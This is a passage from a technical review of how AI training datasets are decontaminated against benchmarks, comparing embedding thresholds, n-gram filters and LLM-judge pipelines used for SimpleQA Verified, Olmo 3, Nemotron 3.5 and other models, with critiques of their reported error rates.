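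None of these experiments used prompts for fine-tuning. Ma and colleagues show that fine-tuning on Fine-T2I improves image generators. In human comparisons, people preferred one fine-tuned model's images to those from the same model without fine-tuning 80.7% of the time on visual quality and 65.3% on matching the prompt. But this comparison didn't test deduplication by embeddings or by MinHash.

STAR-1 also did not train a model on data from a different filter. Training on its data raised safety scores by 40 percentage points on average across five models and lowered reasoning scores by 1.1. Safety scores fell by 11.9 points when the training data used examples that GPT-4o had rated lower, and by 18.5 points when it left out the written reasoning. Training an 8-billion-parameter model takes 45 minutes on eight graphics cards, so most of the work in testing another filter would be generating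 answers for the prompts it keeps.

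## What survives in evaluation sets

Filters like those used for STAR-1 also affect what a benchmark score means, both when a benchmark repeats its own questions and when copies of those questions remain in the training data.

### Repeats inside a benchmark

OpenAI's SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions that test what a model knows without a web search. Of these, 119 ask when some municipality in Colombia was founded, so training a model on a single list of Colombian towns could raise its accuracy by up to 2.7 percentage points. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, suspect that such groups of similar questions came from individual question writers with poor incentives.

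Repeats also make a score less precise. If a model's results on any two questions in a group of m have a correlation of ρ, the group carries as much information as

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With a correlation of 0.2, the 119 questions are worth about five.

Haas and colleagues removed most of the repeats from SimpleQA without any similarity score. Every SimpleQA question lists the web pages that support its answer, and the team kept only one question per source page, which cut the set from 4,326 to 3,095. They then compared the remaining questions using Gemini embeddings and removed those with a cosine of 0.77 or more, which left 2,871. They report that this cut-off works well but give no error rates. Finally, they computed TF-IDF vectors and read every pair with a cosine above 0.4, which left 2,664 questions. Reading pairs by hand is practical at this size because 2,871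 questions form only 4.1 million pairs, and few of them share enough words to reach 0.4.

The table shows examples of what each method caught. The counts refer to the original SimpleQA.

| Method | Group | Kept | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 119 questions on when Colombian municipalities were founded | the date for Tipacoque | the years for Motavita and Turbo |
| TF-IDF and reading | 8 questions on the codes of Indian transport offices | the district with code SK-06 | the codes for Androth and Phek |
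| TF-IDF and reading | 7 questions on episodes of *South Park* | the first appearance of Aunt Jemima | the episodes in which Randy becomes a school chef and Stan asks about dogs' noses |

The questions about Androth and Phek differ in little but the place names, and their cosine similarity on raw word counts is 0.86. Both survived the embedding step, so the encoder presumably scored their similarity below the 0.77 threshold. The embedding step removed both the Motavita and Turbo questions, although their word-count cosine is only 0.67. Embeddings therefore miss some near-duplicates that word counts catch, even at a fairly low threshold, so running both methods was sensible here.

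None of the removed questions in the table repeats the one the team kept. Each has its own answer, so Xin would label most of them changed instances and count their removal from training data as a mistake. Removing them from a benchmark is reasonable, though, because the aim is to test many different things. A benchmark containing P0, the problem about Tom's apples, gains little from P3, which asks for the same addition with new numbers. Removing the *South Park* questions is harder to justify, since someone may remember one episode and not another.

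The removals barely changed the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model the team tested. Its F1, which here combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly, was 54.3% before the embedding step and 54.4% after each of the two steps. This does not show that the repeats were harmless, because when choosing which question in a group to keep, the team preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. That preference lowers scores and could have hidden a gain from removing the repeats.

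Keeping the hardest question of each group also favours questions whose official answer is wrong, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. Haas and colleagues later checked the sources and removed another 145 questions with ambiguous or conflicting answers, which raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0% to 56.5%. Anyone who selects questions this way should plan for a similar check.

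### Searching the training data of Olmo 3

Test questions left in training data are harder to study because few developers publish their data. The Allen Institute for AI does, and Spiesberger and colleagues searched the data behind its Olmo 3 models for near-duplicates of questions from four benchmarks:

- MBPP has simple Python tasks, 257 of them in the test set that the team used.
- CodeForces has 468 competitive programming problems.
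- ZebraLogic has 1,000 logic puzzles that the solver completes by filling in a grid.
- MuSR has long stories that require reasoning in several steps, and the team used its 250 murder mysteries.

They used llama-embed-nemotron-8b to embed 1% of the pretraining mix, 1% of the midtraining mix and all of the data for the later stages: about 2 million instruction prompts, 260,000 preference pairs and 169,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Pretraining data is by far the largest part, so the search probably missed many duplicates there. For each test question, they took the training texts with the highest cosine similarity and had an LLM, Gemini 3 Flash, judge which were duplicates.

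The judge found at least one duplicate for every MBPP task and for 76% of the CodeForces problems (77.5% according to an appendix). It found none for MuSR, whose closest matches had a cosine similarity of only about 0.40.

### What the judge counted as a duplicate

Spiesberger and colleagues call a training text a semantic duplicate if it has the same content as the test question, whatever the wording. Their definition includes a harder problem whose solution also solves the test question, but excludes an easier one whose solution solves only part of it.

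One MBPP task asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The judge matched it with a training prompt that asks for the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. Replacing each 0 with 1 and each 1 with −1 turns the first task into the second. Measures of shared wording can't detect this link, which a programmer would recognise.

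For CodeForces, the judge's instructions were looser than this definition. A final prompt instructed it to accept a training problem that gives "significant algorithmic insight required to solve a major part" of the test problem, which a text could do without giving the whole solution.

The team had an LLM sort the confirmed pairs by type. The last column gives the label that Xin's reviewers would probably have used.

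| Relation of the training text to the test question | CodeForces | MBPP | Probable label in Xin's audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% | equivalent |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% | equivalent |
| Same task in another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% | equivalent |
| Translation into another human language | 1.6% | 1.0% | equivalent |
| Complementary problem with the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% | unclear |
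| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% | unclear, perhaps solution exposure |
| Different problem solved by the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% | related but distinct |

The first four rows, in which the training text states the same problem, account for only 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs. About 310 of the 1,150 confirmed CodeForces pairs therefore state the same problem. Even if each belonged to a different test problem, they would cover only two thirds of the benchmark, so the 76% figure depends on counting problems that share an algorithm.

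### How often the judge was wrong

To check the judge, the researchers labelled some pairs by hand and ran the judge ten times on each. The CodeForces check used 23 problems per category. The judge marked all the equivalent and near-verbatim pairs as duplicates, but it missed 30% of the pairs in which the test question was a special case of the training problem. It wrongly marked 4% of the pairs in which the training problem solved only part of the test question, and none of the merely related or unrelated pairs.

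On MBPP, with up to 20 pairs per category, the judge missed 16.5% of the special cases and wrongly accepted 5.5% of the partial solutions and 4.5% of the unrelated pairs. Its labels were fairly consistent from run to run, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.78 on CodeForces and 0.90 on MBPP (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance).

Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that these errors make their duplicate rates too low, because the judge misses more duplicates than it wrongly accepts. That may be right for the share of pairs that are duplicates. It is less convincing for the share of test questions with at least one duplicate, because every extra candidate gives the judge another chance to accept a false duplicate. If it wrongly accepted 4.5% of unrelated texts at random, 99% of test questions with 100 unrelated candidates would have at least one false duplicate.

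Such errors can explain little of the MBPP result, because the researchers found a duplicate for 90% of the tasks when they checked only the closest match.

The CodeForces result is less secure. Only 28% of the problems had a duplicate as their closest match, and the share with any duplicate rose above 75% only after the judge had seen 100 candidates per problem. With that many candidates, an error rate of 1% on unrelated texts would give 63% of the problems at least one false duplicate. The hand check included only 46 related or unrelated CodeForces pairs, too few to detect a rate that low. Errors probably fall on the more similar candidates and not at random, so the real inflation may be much smaller. Reading one confirmed duplicate for each of 50 test problems would help settle this.

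### Filters that remove almost none of them

The team also tested standard decontamination filters on the duplicates. The best filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters combined removed 10.87% for CodeForces and 0.57% for MBPP.

Some of this failure follows from the definition of a duplicate, since a filter that matches wording isn't designed to remove a different problem that needs the same algorithm. If the shares in the table above apply, and everything the filters removed stated the same problem as the test question, the combined filters caught about 40% of the CodeForces pairs that state the same problem, which is poor but far better than 10.87%.

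For MBPP, the same calculation gives less than 2%, so the filters fail under either definition. MBPP tasks are very short. One reads, in full, "Write a function to find the volume of a sphere." It has only ten words, so it contains no 13-word sequence to match. The matching training text is a one-line C function with no description.

The comparison may also be unfair to the filters, because the Olmo team had already removed the most easily found copies from part of the data. *Olmo 3* describes using decon to scan the midtraining data and the long-document data, which came from the same pools, for every benchmark in the team's evaluation suite. A test on unfiltered data would probably show higher removal rates.

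Spiesberger and colleagues also collected the decontamination methods disclosed for nine model releases, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5. Almost every method they could identify compares wording. DeepSeek-R1's developers used 10-grams, several teams used 13-grams, and Anthropic used 20-grams along with exact and substring matching for Claude Opus 4.5. Only Google mentioned a check for meaning, for Gemini 2.5, without naming the method. The list ends in late 2025, and NVIDIA has since used an LLM judge for its Nemotron 3.5 models, so practice may be changing.

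Other researchers have also found leaks that exact search misses. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which presents a tool for searching very large corpora that also matches similar wording, lists 36 test questions that only its soft search flagged, with a manual check of each. One match is a web sentence explaining how direct current differs from alternating current. Such a sentence gives away an answer without restating the question, so comparing questions only with other questions would miss it.

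### Duplicate rate and cosine similarity

The researchers also plotted the share of candidates that the judge labeled duplicates against cosine similarity, using 128,408 pairs of training and test texts.

| Cosine | Share that were duplicates |
|---|---|
| below about 0.35 | under 1% |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | rises steeply |
| above 0.8 | 60% to 85% |

They suggest a practical threshold between 0.5 and 0.6, where the curve is steepest. That seems too low for a filter that deletes text automatically. If the curve climbs from near zero to between 60% and 85%, its steepest part is probably at about 30% to 40%, so most texts just above the threshold would not be duplicates even by the team's broad definition. The range makes more sense for choosing which pairs a judge should read.

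They recommend replacing cosine thresholds with a small model that decides whether two items are duplicates. For each programming benchmark, they trained one classifier on the judge's labels. On validation pairs, both classifiers had about 97% precision, and recall was 84% for CodeForces and 89% for MBPP.

These figures measure agreement with the judge, so they don't show whether the classifiers learned its mistakes. Precision also depends on how common duplicates are, and they made up a quarter of the validation pairs. If only one candidate in a hundred were a duplicate, the CodeForces classifier's error rate on non-duplicates (3 of 384) would imply a precision of about 52%.

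### ZebraLogic puzzles in the reinforcement learning data

The clearest leak involved exact copies rather than paraphrases. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic puzzles, with their solutions, in the reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3 Instruct. For puzzles with a grid of 4 × 4 or larger, the share was 70% or more. They checked only the ten closest texts for each puzzle, so the true share could be higher. The Olmo team has since fixed the leak.

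A hash or an n-gram filter can easily find exact copies, so probably nobody compared this dataset with this benchmark. The Olmo team had concentrated on midtraining because earlier research suggested that models memorise most near the end of training, but reinforcement learning comes even later. The team also found similar gaps in midtraining, where an early version of decon failed on the reading test SQuAD because of a preprocessing error. Dataset builders can test for such gaps by planting a few known test questions in each dataset and checking that the filter removes them.

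The leak's effect on the published score is uncertain. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct scored 18% on ZebraLogic after instruction training, 28.4% after preference training and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues found no copies in the preference data, so they attribute the first rise to better reasoning. They think the leak probably caused the second rise, of 4.5 points.

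That is plausible, but nobody trained the model without the leaked puzzles for comparison. The first rise was larger and happened without a leak, so some of the second rise could also be real improvement. Reinforcement learning may also leak less than ordinary training on the same items, because it doesn't require showing the model the stored solution as text.

The leak probably did not change the model's rank. In the comparison that the Allen Institute published with *Olmo 3*, the model scored 32.9%, between Qwen 3 8B without reasoning (25.4%) and Qwen 3 VL 8B Instruct (64.3%). Its earlier score of 28.4% also falls between them.

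### What training on duplicates does to scores

To measure the effect of duplicates, the team split each benchmark in half and trained Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of one half, with worked reasoning by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested the model on that half, the other half and a related control benchmark. The duplicates were exact copies or rewritten versions. For MuSR, for example, the team generated new stories with the same logical structure but some irrelevant details changed. They also tried training on the non-duplicate texts in Olmo 3's data that had the highest cosine similarity to the benchmark.

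| Benchmark (control) | Trained on | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (True Detective) | nothing extra | | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| | exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| | new stories with changed details | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| | similar non-duplicates | | 68.6% | 25.1% |
| ZebraLogic (ARC Challenge) | nothing extra | | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| | exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
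| | paraphrases | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| | similar non-duplicates | | 22.9% | |
| MBPP (HumanEval) | nothing extra | | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| | exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| | new Python solutions | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| | similar non-duplicates | | 48.8% | 53.1% |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 21 points on both halves. The model can't have memorised stories it never saw, so it must have learned something about solving this type of mystery. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation because the control score did not move, but that is weak evidence that the new skill was narrow. Olmo 3 is close to guessing on the control, True Detective, as they acknowledge, and a model can learn something useful and still fail a test that is far too hard for it.

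The MBPP results suggest the opposite, since training on new solutions also raised the control score by almost 12 points. The unseen half gained 7.2 points, but each score has a standard error of 3.4 points, so that gain could be due to chance.

The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because the model's earlier training had already included about half of the puzzles, including many of the supposedly unseen ones. Exact copies helped, but rewritten puzzles did not, and the most heavily rewritten ones lowered accuracy by more than 8 points on both halves. The team tentatively suggests that combining several changes made the training puzzles too different from the test puzzles.

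Similar texts that were not duplicates produced no meaningful gain on any benchmark, and on ZebraLogic they lowered accuracy by 14 points. This matters for filtering because it suggests that texts which merely resemble a test question do little to inflate its score. The evidence is strongest for MBPP and weaker for MuSR, where even the closest "similar" text had a cosine similarity of only about 0.40.

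### A more realistic amount of contamination

Those experiments used far more duplicates than a training set would contain by accident, so the team ran another with fewer. They reasoned that 40% of the closest 0.1% of matches to an MBPP task were duplicates, or 4 duplicates of that task per 10,000 training examples. They applied this rate to MuSR because Olmo 3's data contained no duplicates of it. The training set had 10,000 ordinary examples. For the contaminated version, they replaced 500 of these with rewritten MuSR stories, four for each of 125 test questions. Another version used exact copies instead.

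The table shows accuracy after ten passes through the data.

| Model | Test questions | Clean data | Rewritten duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | seen | 52.5% | 69.4% | 75.5% |
| | unseen | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | seen | 60.4% | 73.6% | 99.2% |
| | unseen | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | seen | 62.3% | 77.6% | 100.0% |
| | unseen | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

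Rewritten duplicates raised accuracy on unseen questions by 10 to 11 points in all three models, and each difference was statistically significant. Olmo's gain was the least stable. It was absent after five passes, and part of it arose because the accuracy of the model trained on clean data fell from 57.4% to 51.0%, which is barely above chance since each mystery has two suspects.

The dose of duplicates is less realistic than the team suggests. It is the rate for MBPP, whose elementary tasks are common in programming tutorials, while the natural rate for MuSR was zero. An appendix also reports "tens to one hundred" duplicates per MBPP task across the whole search. If that is the total, and not just the number the judge confirmed, the true rate is far below 4 in 10,000, because the instruction data alone has 2 million prompts. Rewritten duplicates make up 5% of the contaminated set, so the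 experiment is better evidence of what happens when a developer trains on a family of problems that includes the benchmark, whether on purpose or by accident, for example when synthetic data imitates public tests.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Spiesberger and colleagues found that filters remove hardly any duplicates, whereas Xin found that embedding cut-offs remove far too much. Both can be right, because they tested different filters and counted different errors, and a filter can make many errors of both kinds. Spiesberger and colleagues started from confirmed duplicates and counted how many the filters missed. Xin started from the deletions and counted how many were mistakes, with a headline result of 52 out of 59 at a cosine of 0.80.

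The studies roughly agree where they measure the same thing. Xin also found that the rule based on shared wording missed 70% of the leaks in the held-out data.

The two studies seem to conflict most over high cosine scores. Spiesberger's judge accepted at least 60% of the pairs above 0.8 as duplicates, while Xin's reviewers rejected most of the deletions at 0.80 and above. The encoders differ, so their scores are not on the same scale. The studies also define duplicates differently, and their subject matter makes this difference more important. Xin's changed instances have different answers, whereas changing the story in a programming problem often leaves the required program the same, and Spiesberger and colleagues count the result as a duplicate. Their definition would make some of Xin's 52 mistakes correct deletions, while Xin's would make most of the CodeForces duplicates in Spiesberger's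 study texts worth keeping.

The right definition for a builder depends on whether solving a different problem with the same algorithm raises a benchmark score unfairly. The team did not train on CodeForces duplicates, so its experiments don't show whether this happens on CodeForces. The closest test was on ZebraLogic, where the team replaced categories such as colours with shapes and shuffled the clues, but kept the logic the same. After training on those puzzles, accuracy was 36.0% on the seen half and 36.8% on the unseen half, compared with 36.9% without that training. This is weak evidence because it comes from one benchmark that had already leaked, but it gives a builder no reason to delete every problem that shares an algorithm with a test question.

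## Several scores to find candidates, then a judge

A filter with a single threshold has to find every pair that might be a leak, which requires a low threshold, and decide which texts to delete, which requires a high one. Some projects now separate these steps. They use scores that take little compute to shortlist similar pairs, then an LLM judge reads each pair and decides. The judge-based rule that Xin audited works this way and had 98% precision and recall on held-out pairs.

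### How NVIDIA filtered the data for Nemotron 3.5

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* documents such a pipeline in detail. The team compared its fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data with roughly 30,000 questions from 30 benchmarks, in seven steps:

1. Reduce each training sample to its problem statement, and strip any template text that recurs across its dataset.
2. Compute a verbatim score, which is the share of the test question's word 8-grams and 13-grams that also occur in the sample.
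3. Compute a semantic score. The pipeline cuts both texts into windows of 512 bytes, with a new window starting every 256 bytes, and embeds each window with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. The score is the highest cosine between any window of the sample and any window of the question.
4. For each test question, shortlist the 20 samples with the highest combined score, plus the top two on each score alone.
5. Pass a pair on to the judge only if its semantic score is at least 0.75 or its verbatim score is at least 0.5.
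6. Have the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, write a one-sentence reason, then choose a label and rate the unfair advantage from 0 to 4.
7. Delete the sample if any of its pairs has a contaminating label and a severity of 3 or more.

Four of the six labels count as contamination: direct copy, paraphrase, answer leakage (solving the training problem yields the test answer) and method leakage. The other two are for texts that share only a topic or format and texts that share nothing.

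The overlapping windows reduce the problem of long texts. Any passage of up to 256 bytes fits entirely inside at least one window, and taking the highest cosine keeps the rest of the document from diluting the match. But P0, the problem about Tom's apples, is 71 bytes long, so it would still fill only 14% of its window.

The pipeline deleted 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the data, which matched 1,808 test questions. MMLU-Pro accounted for 1,254 of those questions, and a quarter of the problems in MATH-500 had a match. Some deleted samples were MATH problems translated into Chinese, which share almost no n-grams with the originals. The judge rated as severe only about 3% of the pairs it read, so a filter that deleted everything past the gate would usually have been wrong by the judge's standard.

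To measure recall, the team altered the questions of two benchmarks in 13 ways, from typos to translation, and at several strengths. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, the verbatim score alone found 26% of the altered questions at a cut-off of 0.5, and the semantic score alone found 61% at a cut-off of 0.85. Neither score flagged any unrelated questions at these cut-offs. The judge found 87.5% of the altered questions on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 79.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Across both benchmarks, it wrongly flagged one of 12,763 unrelated questions.

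The unrelated questions used to measure that false-positive rate came from other benchmarks in the same field, and none was a changed instance like P2 or P3. With the same encoder, a cosine threshold of 0.85 also flagged none of these questions, yet most of the pairs it added in Xin's maths corpora were not leaks. The test shows that the judge recognizes disguised copies, but it gives little evidence of how many lookalikes the judge deletes by mistake.

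### What each retriever adds

The shortlist can also come from word-based scores alone. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* presents TerminalHorizon, a system that generates training tasks for agents that work at a command line. The team compared 1,535 of these tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 benchmark groups, which makes only five million pairs. It used four retrievers:

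- **Exact runs of 13 or 14 tokens** find verbatim copies, even inside long texts. The longer length is redundant, because two texts that share 14 consecutive tokens also share 13.
- **Jaccard similarity on 5-grams** finds lightly edited copies of similar length, such as P1, which has no 13-gram in common with P0.
- **TF-IDF cosine on single words and word pairs** finds texts with the same vocabulary in a different order. The team fitted the weights on the training tasks and the benchmark together.
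- **Formula-aware 8-grams** keep operators and LaTeX commands as tokens. "Solve 3 * x + 4 = 2 * x + 9" has seven ordinary tokens but twelve with the operators, which is enough for five 8-grams. The ranking uses the number of shared 8-grams and does not divide by length, so a copied formula still counts in a long task.

For each benchmark, the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, received every exact match, the top ten pairs by TF-IDF, the top five by Jaccard similarity and the top five by formula overlap. There were no exact matches. The judge read 190 pairs and labelled none of them contaminated or uncertain.

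The result is convincing for copied wording, since the highest Jaccard similarity was 0.006 and the highest TF-IDF cosine was 0.083. It is weaker for paraphrases, because the team ran no embedding search. For GSM8K, the judge read only 15 of about two million pairs, all 15 selected by word-based scores. The team planted no altered test questions, so the 190 rejections do not show whether the judge would have recognized a leak.

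### How the test prompts reach the judge

Suppose P0 is a test question and the variants are in the training data. The table gives the scores that can be calculated by hand. The TF-IDF column uses raw counts of words and word pairs because IDF weights depend on the corpus.

| Prompt | Nemotron's verbatim score (8-grams) | TerminalHorizon's 5-gram Jaccard | TF-IDF (raw counts) | Should the judge reject it as a leak? |
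|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, "gets" | 2/8 = 0.25 | 6/16 = 0.38 | 0.91 | yes |
| P2, "sells" | 2/8 = 0.25 | 6/16 = 0.38 | 0.91 | no |
| P3, new numbers | 1/8 = 0.13 | 4/18 = 0.22 | 0.82 | no, but builders disagree |
| P4, paraphrase | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | yes |
| P5, sentences swapped | 1/8 = 0.13 | 7/15 = 0.47 | 0.97 | yes |
| P6, long page quoting P0 | 8/8 = 1 | 11/996 = 0.01 | 0.13 | yes |

In NVIDIA's pipeline, only P6 reaches the judge through its wording. The other five need a semantic score of 0.75, which all of them would probably reach, since nine encoders gave Cao's reworded headline at least 0.82. P2 and P3, which are not leaks, would also pass, but this does no harm here because the judge still has to check them.

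TerminalHorizon's retrievers would find all six variants if each were a training task by itself. Even P4 scores 0.24, well above the highest TF-IDF cosine in the real data, because it keeps "Tom", "apples" and both numbers. Its score would fall to 0.07 if the paraphrase also changed Tom to Ann and the apples to marbles, and to about 0.03 if P4 appeared unchanged inside a thousand-word task. Unrelated pairs could then fill the ten places on the shortlist. The judge's instructions count a problem with renamed entities as contamination, but the retrievers may never pass such a problem to the judge.

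### Leaks that never reach the judge

NVIDIA's team acknowledges that the pipeline keeps any leaked sample that misses the shortlist or the gate. The shortlist holds at most 24 samples per question, and the team deleted an average of more than 11 per matched question, so some questions probably had more than 24 leaked copies. If the team built one shortlist for the whole dataset, the extra copies stayed in. The team processed the data in shards, and a separate shortlist for each shard would have caught more of these copies, but the team does not report which approach it used. A builder can avoid the problem by deleting the confirmed leaks and repeating the search until the judge finds no more.

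The recall figures do not seem to include this loss. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks, and the test had 4,361 altered versions of them, or 49 per task. A single search with a shortlist of 24 per task could have found at most 49% of the versions, but the team measured 87.5% recall. The test must have used a longer shortlist or searched the versions in separate batches.

The judge can miss a match in a long document because it receives at most 8,000 characters of each text, taken from the beginning and the end. P6 is short enough to fit. If a 3,000-word page quoted P0 in the middle, the verbatim score would be 1 and the pair would reach the judge, but the text sent to the judge would leave out the quotation. Sending the judge the window that produced the match would fix this. TerminalHorizon's judge reads both texts in full.

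Both teams also searched only the problem statements, so neither pipeline would catch a test question that appears in a model-written answer to some other prompt. TerminalHorizon's training data consist of 2,852 recorded attempts at the tasks, averaging 53 turns each, and the team describes no search of that text for test questions.

### How often judges are wrong

A judge can also reject a real leak. NVIDIA's team reports recall for each kind of alteration, with the verbatim score, the semantic score and the judge combined:

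| Alteration | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Copy inserted among other questions | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Translation | 94.7% | 79.4% |
| Only the middle of the question kept | 82.6% | 63.1% |
| More general version of the problem | 73.6% | 65.0% |
| Words deleted at random | 67.1% | 55.3% |

Many of the misses in the last three rows may be reasonable. Half a question with a third of its words missing may no longer identify the original, but the team counted every altered version as a leak. The pipeline also missed one in five translations, which is more worrying because a good translation of a GPQA question reveals as much as a copy.

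More general problems are hard for other judges too, including the one that Spiesberger and colleagues tested on CodeForces.

In the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues at Cisco (2025) show how much a judge can discard. They searched public fine-tuning datasets for benchmark test questions, using exact matching, 8-grams, and embeddings with a cosine cut-off of about 0.8. An LLM judge then read some of the embedding matches. The table gives the share of each benchmark's questions that each method flagged.

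| Benchmark | Training dataset | Exact match | Embeddings | Embeddings and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | OpenOrca | 0% | 90.6% | 0.8% |
| MATH | Tülu 3 | 0% | 52.6% | 5.3% |
| HumanEval | Tülu 3 | 0% | 100% | 46.3% |
| MATH | Open-Platypus | 97.8% | 99.8% | 91.0% |
| CTIBench-RCM (security flaws) | Primus-Reasoning | 83.1% | 91.5% | 74.9% |

The first row is what we would expect if OpenOrca contains many school arithmetic problems but few from GSM8K. Part of the drop may come from the judge reading only a subset of the matches, and the paper does not explain how the team chose that subset. The HumanEval figure could mean that nearly half the tasks leaked in reworded form, or that the judge accepted common programming exercises that resemble them. The paper reports no human check that would show which explanation is right.

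The last two rows are a better test, because the creators of those two datasets disclosed that they had used the benchmarks. In both, the judge confirmed fewer questions than exact matching found. Either the judge rejected real leaks or it never received them, since the team discarded pairs with a cosine above 0.95, assuming exact matching had already caught them. That assumption is risky because a question with a few small typos can score above 0.95 yet share no 8-gram with the original, if every run of eight words contains a typo.

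The Cisco team's n-gram search also flagged only 42.8% of the MATH questions in Open-Platypus, while exact matching flagged 97.8%. An exact copy should share all its 8-grams with the original, so the n-gram step was probably faulty. Running several retrievers on known leaks exposes such errors, which would go unnoticed with only one.

### What a judge costs

NVIDIA deleted 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the data, so the dataset had roughly 23 million samples and about 700 billion possible pairs. If 3% of the judged pairs were severe, and each deleted sample had at least one severe pair, the judge read at least about 700,000 pairs, or one in a million. With up to 16,000 characters per pair and four characters per token, 700,000 pairs contain at most about 2.8 billion tokens. Processing that much text with a strong model takes a lot of compute, but little compared with training.

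If each test question has a candidate list of fixed length, the judge's workload grows with the number of test questions and not with the size of the training set. This makes the workload predictable, but a heavily copied question can have more copies than its list can hold, and the rest are never judged. Sending every pair above a score threshold to the judge removes that limit, but the workload then grows with the training set.

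*IronLLM* (2026), which presents small language models for robots and other devices, uses different methods for pretraining and fine-tuning data. Its developers searched the pretraining data with idf-weighted 5-grams and kept pairs that scored above 0.3 for further checks. They used embeddings only to search the fine-tuning instructions. An LLM judged pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8, and then people inspected them. This saves the compute needed to embed the pretraining data, but it can miss paraphrases there.

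A judge could also help with pretraining data if the shortlist comes from n-grams. *K2-Horizon* scanned all its training data with decon at a threshold of 0.85. Lowering the threshold and letting a judge sort the additional matches would probably have caught some edited copies, though not full paraphrases.

### What the judge counts as the same problem

To separate P1 from P2, a judge has to recognize that "gets" adds apples, as "buys" does, while "sells" takes them away. Current models can easily do this if they work out both answers, but NVIDIA's prompt doesn't include that instruction. It defines a direct copy as one that reproduces the question "verbatim or with only minor edits". P2 differs from P0 by one word, so a judge that went by the size of the edit would delete it.

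TerminalHorizon's instructions are safer here because they tell the judge to compare the two tasks' initial conditions, required transformations and completion criteria. Replacing addition with subtraction changes the required transformation. For short problems, a builder could also have the judge write down the answer to each before choosing a label.

However, comparing answers cannot replace the judge. Some of the MATH-500 problems that NVIDIA's team found had been rewritten to ask for a quantity derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. The answers differ, but anyone who solves the new problem finds the old answer first. The team also lists, among its leaks, a popular puzzle about a short trip that gave the distance as 50 metres instead of 500. Presumably the trick is the same at either distance, so the new number matters much less than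 the new numbers in P3.

P3 fits NVIDIA's definition of method leakage, so the outcome depends on the severity rating. The same is true of the many CodeForces pairs that Spiesberger and colleagues counted as duplicates because one algorithm solves both problems. NVIDIA's prompt describes only the two ends of the scale, 0 for a sample that is harmless to keep and 4 for one that must be removed, and NVIDIA reports no comparison of the ratings with human judgments. It is therefore unclear how the judge separates a 2 from a 3, or whether it does so the same way for arithmetic and programming.
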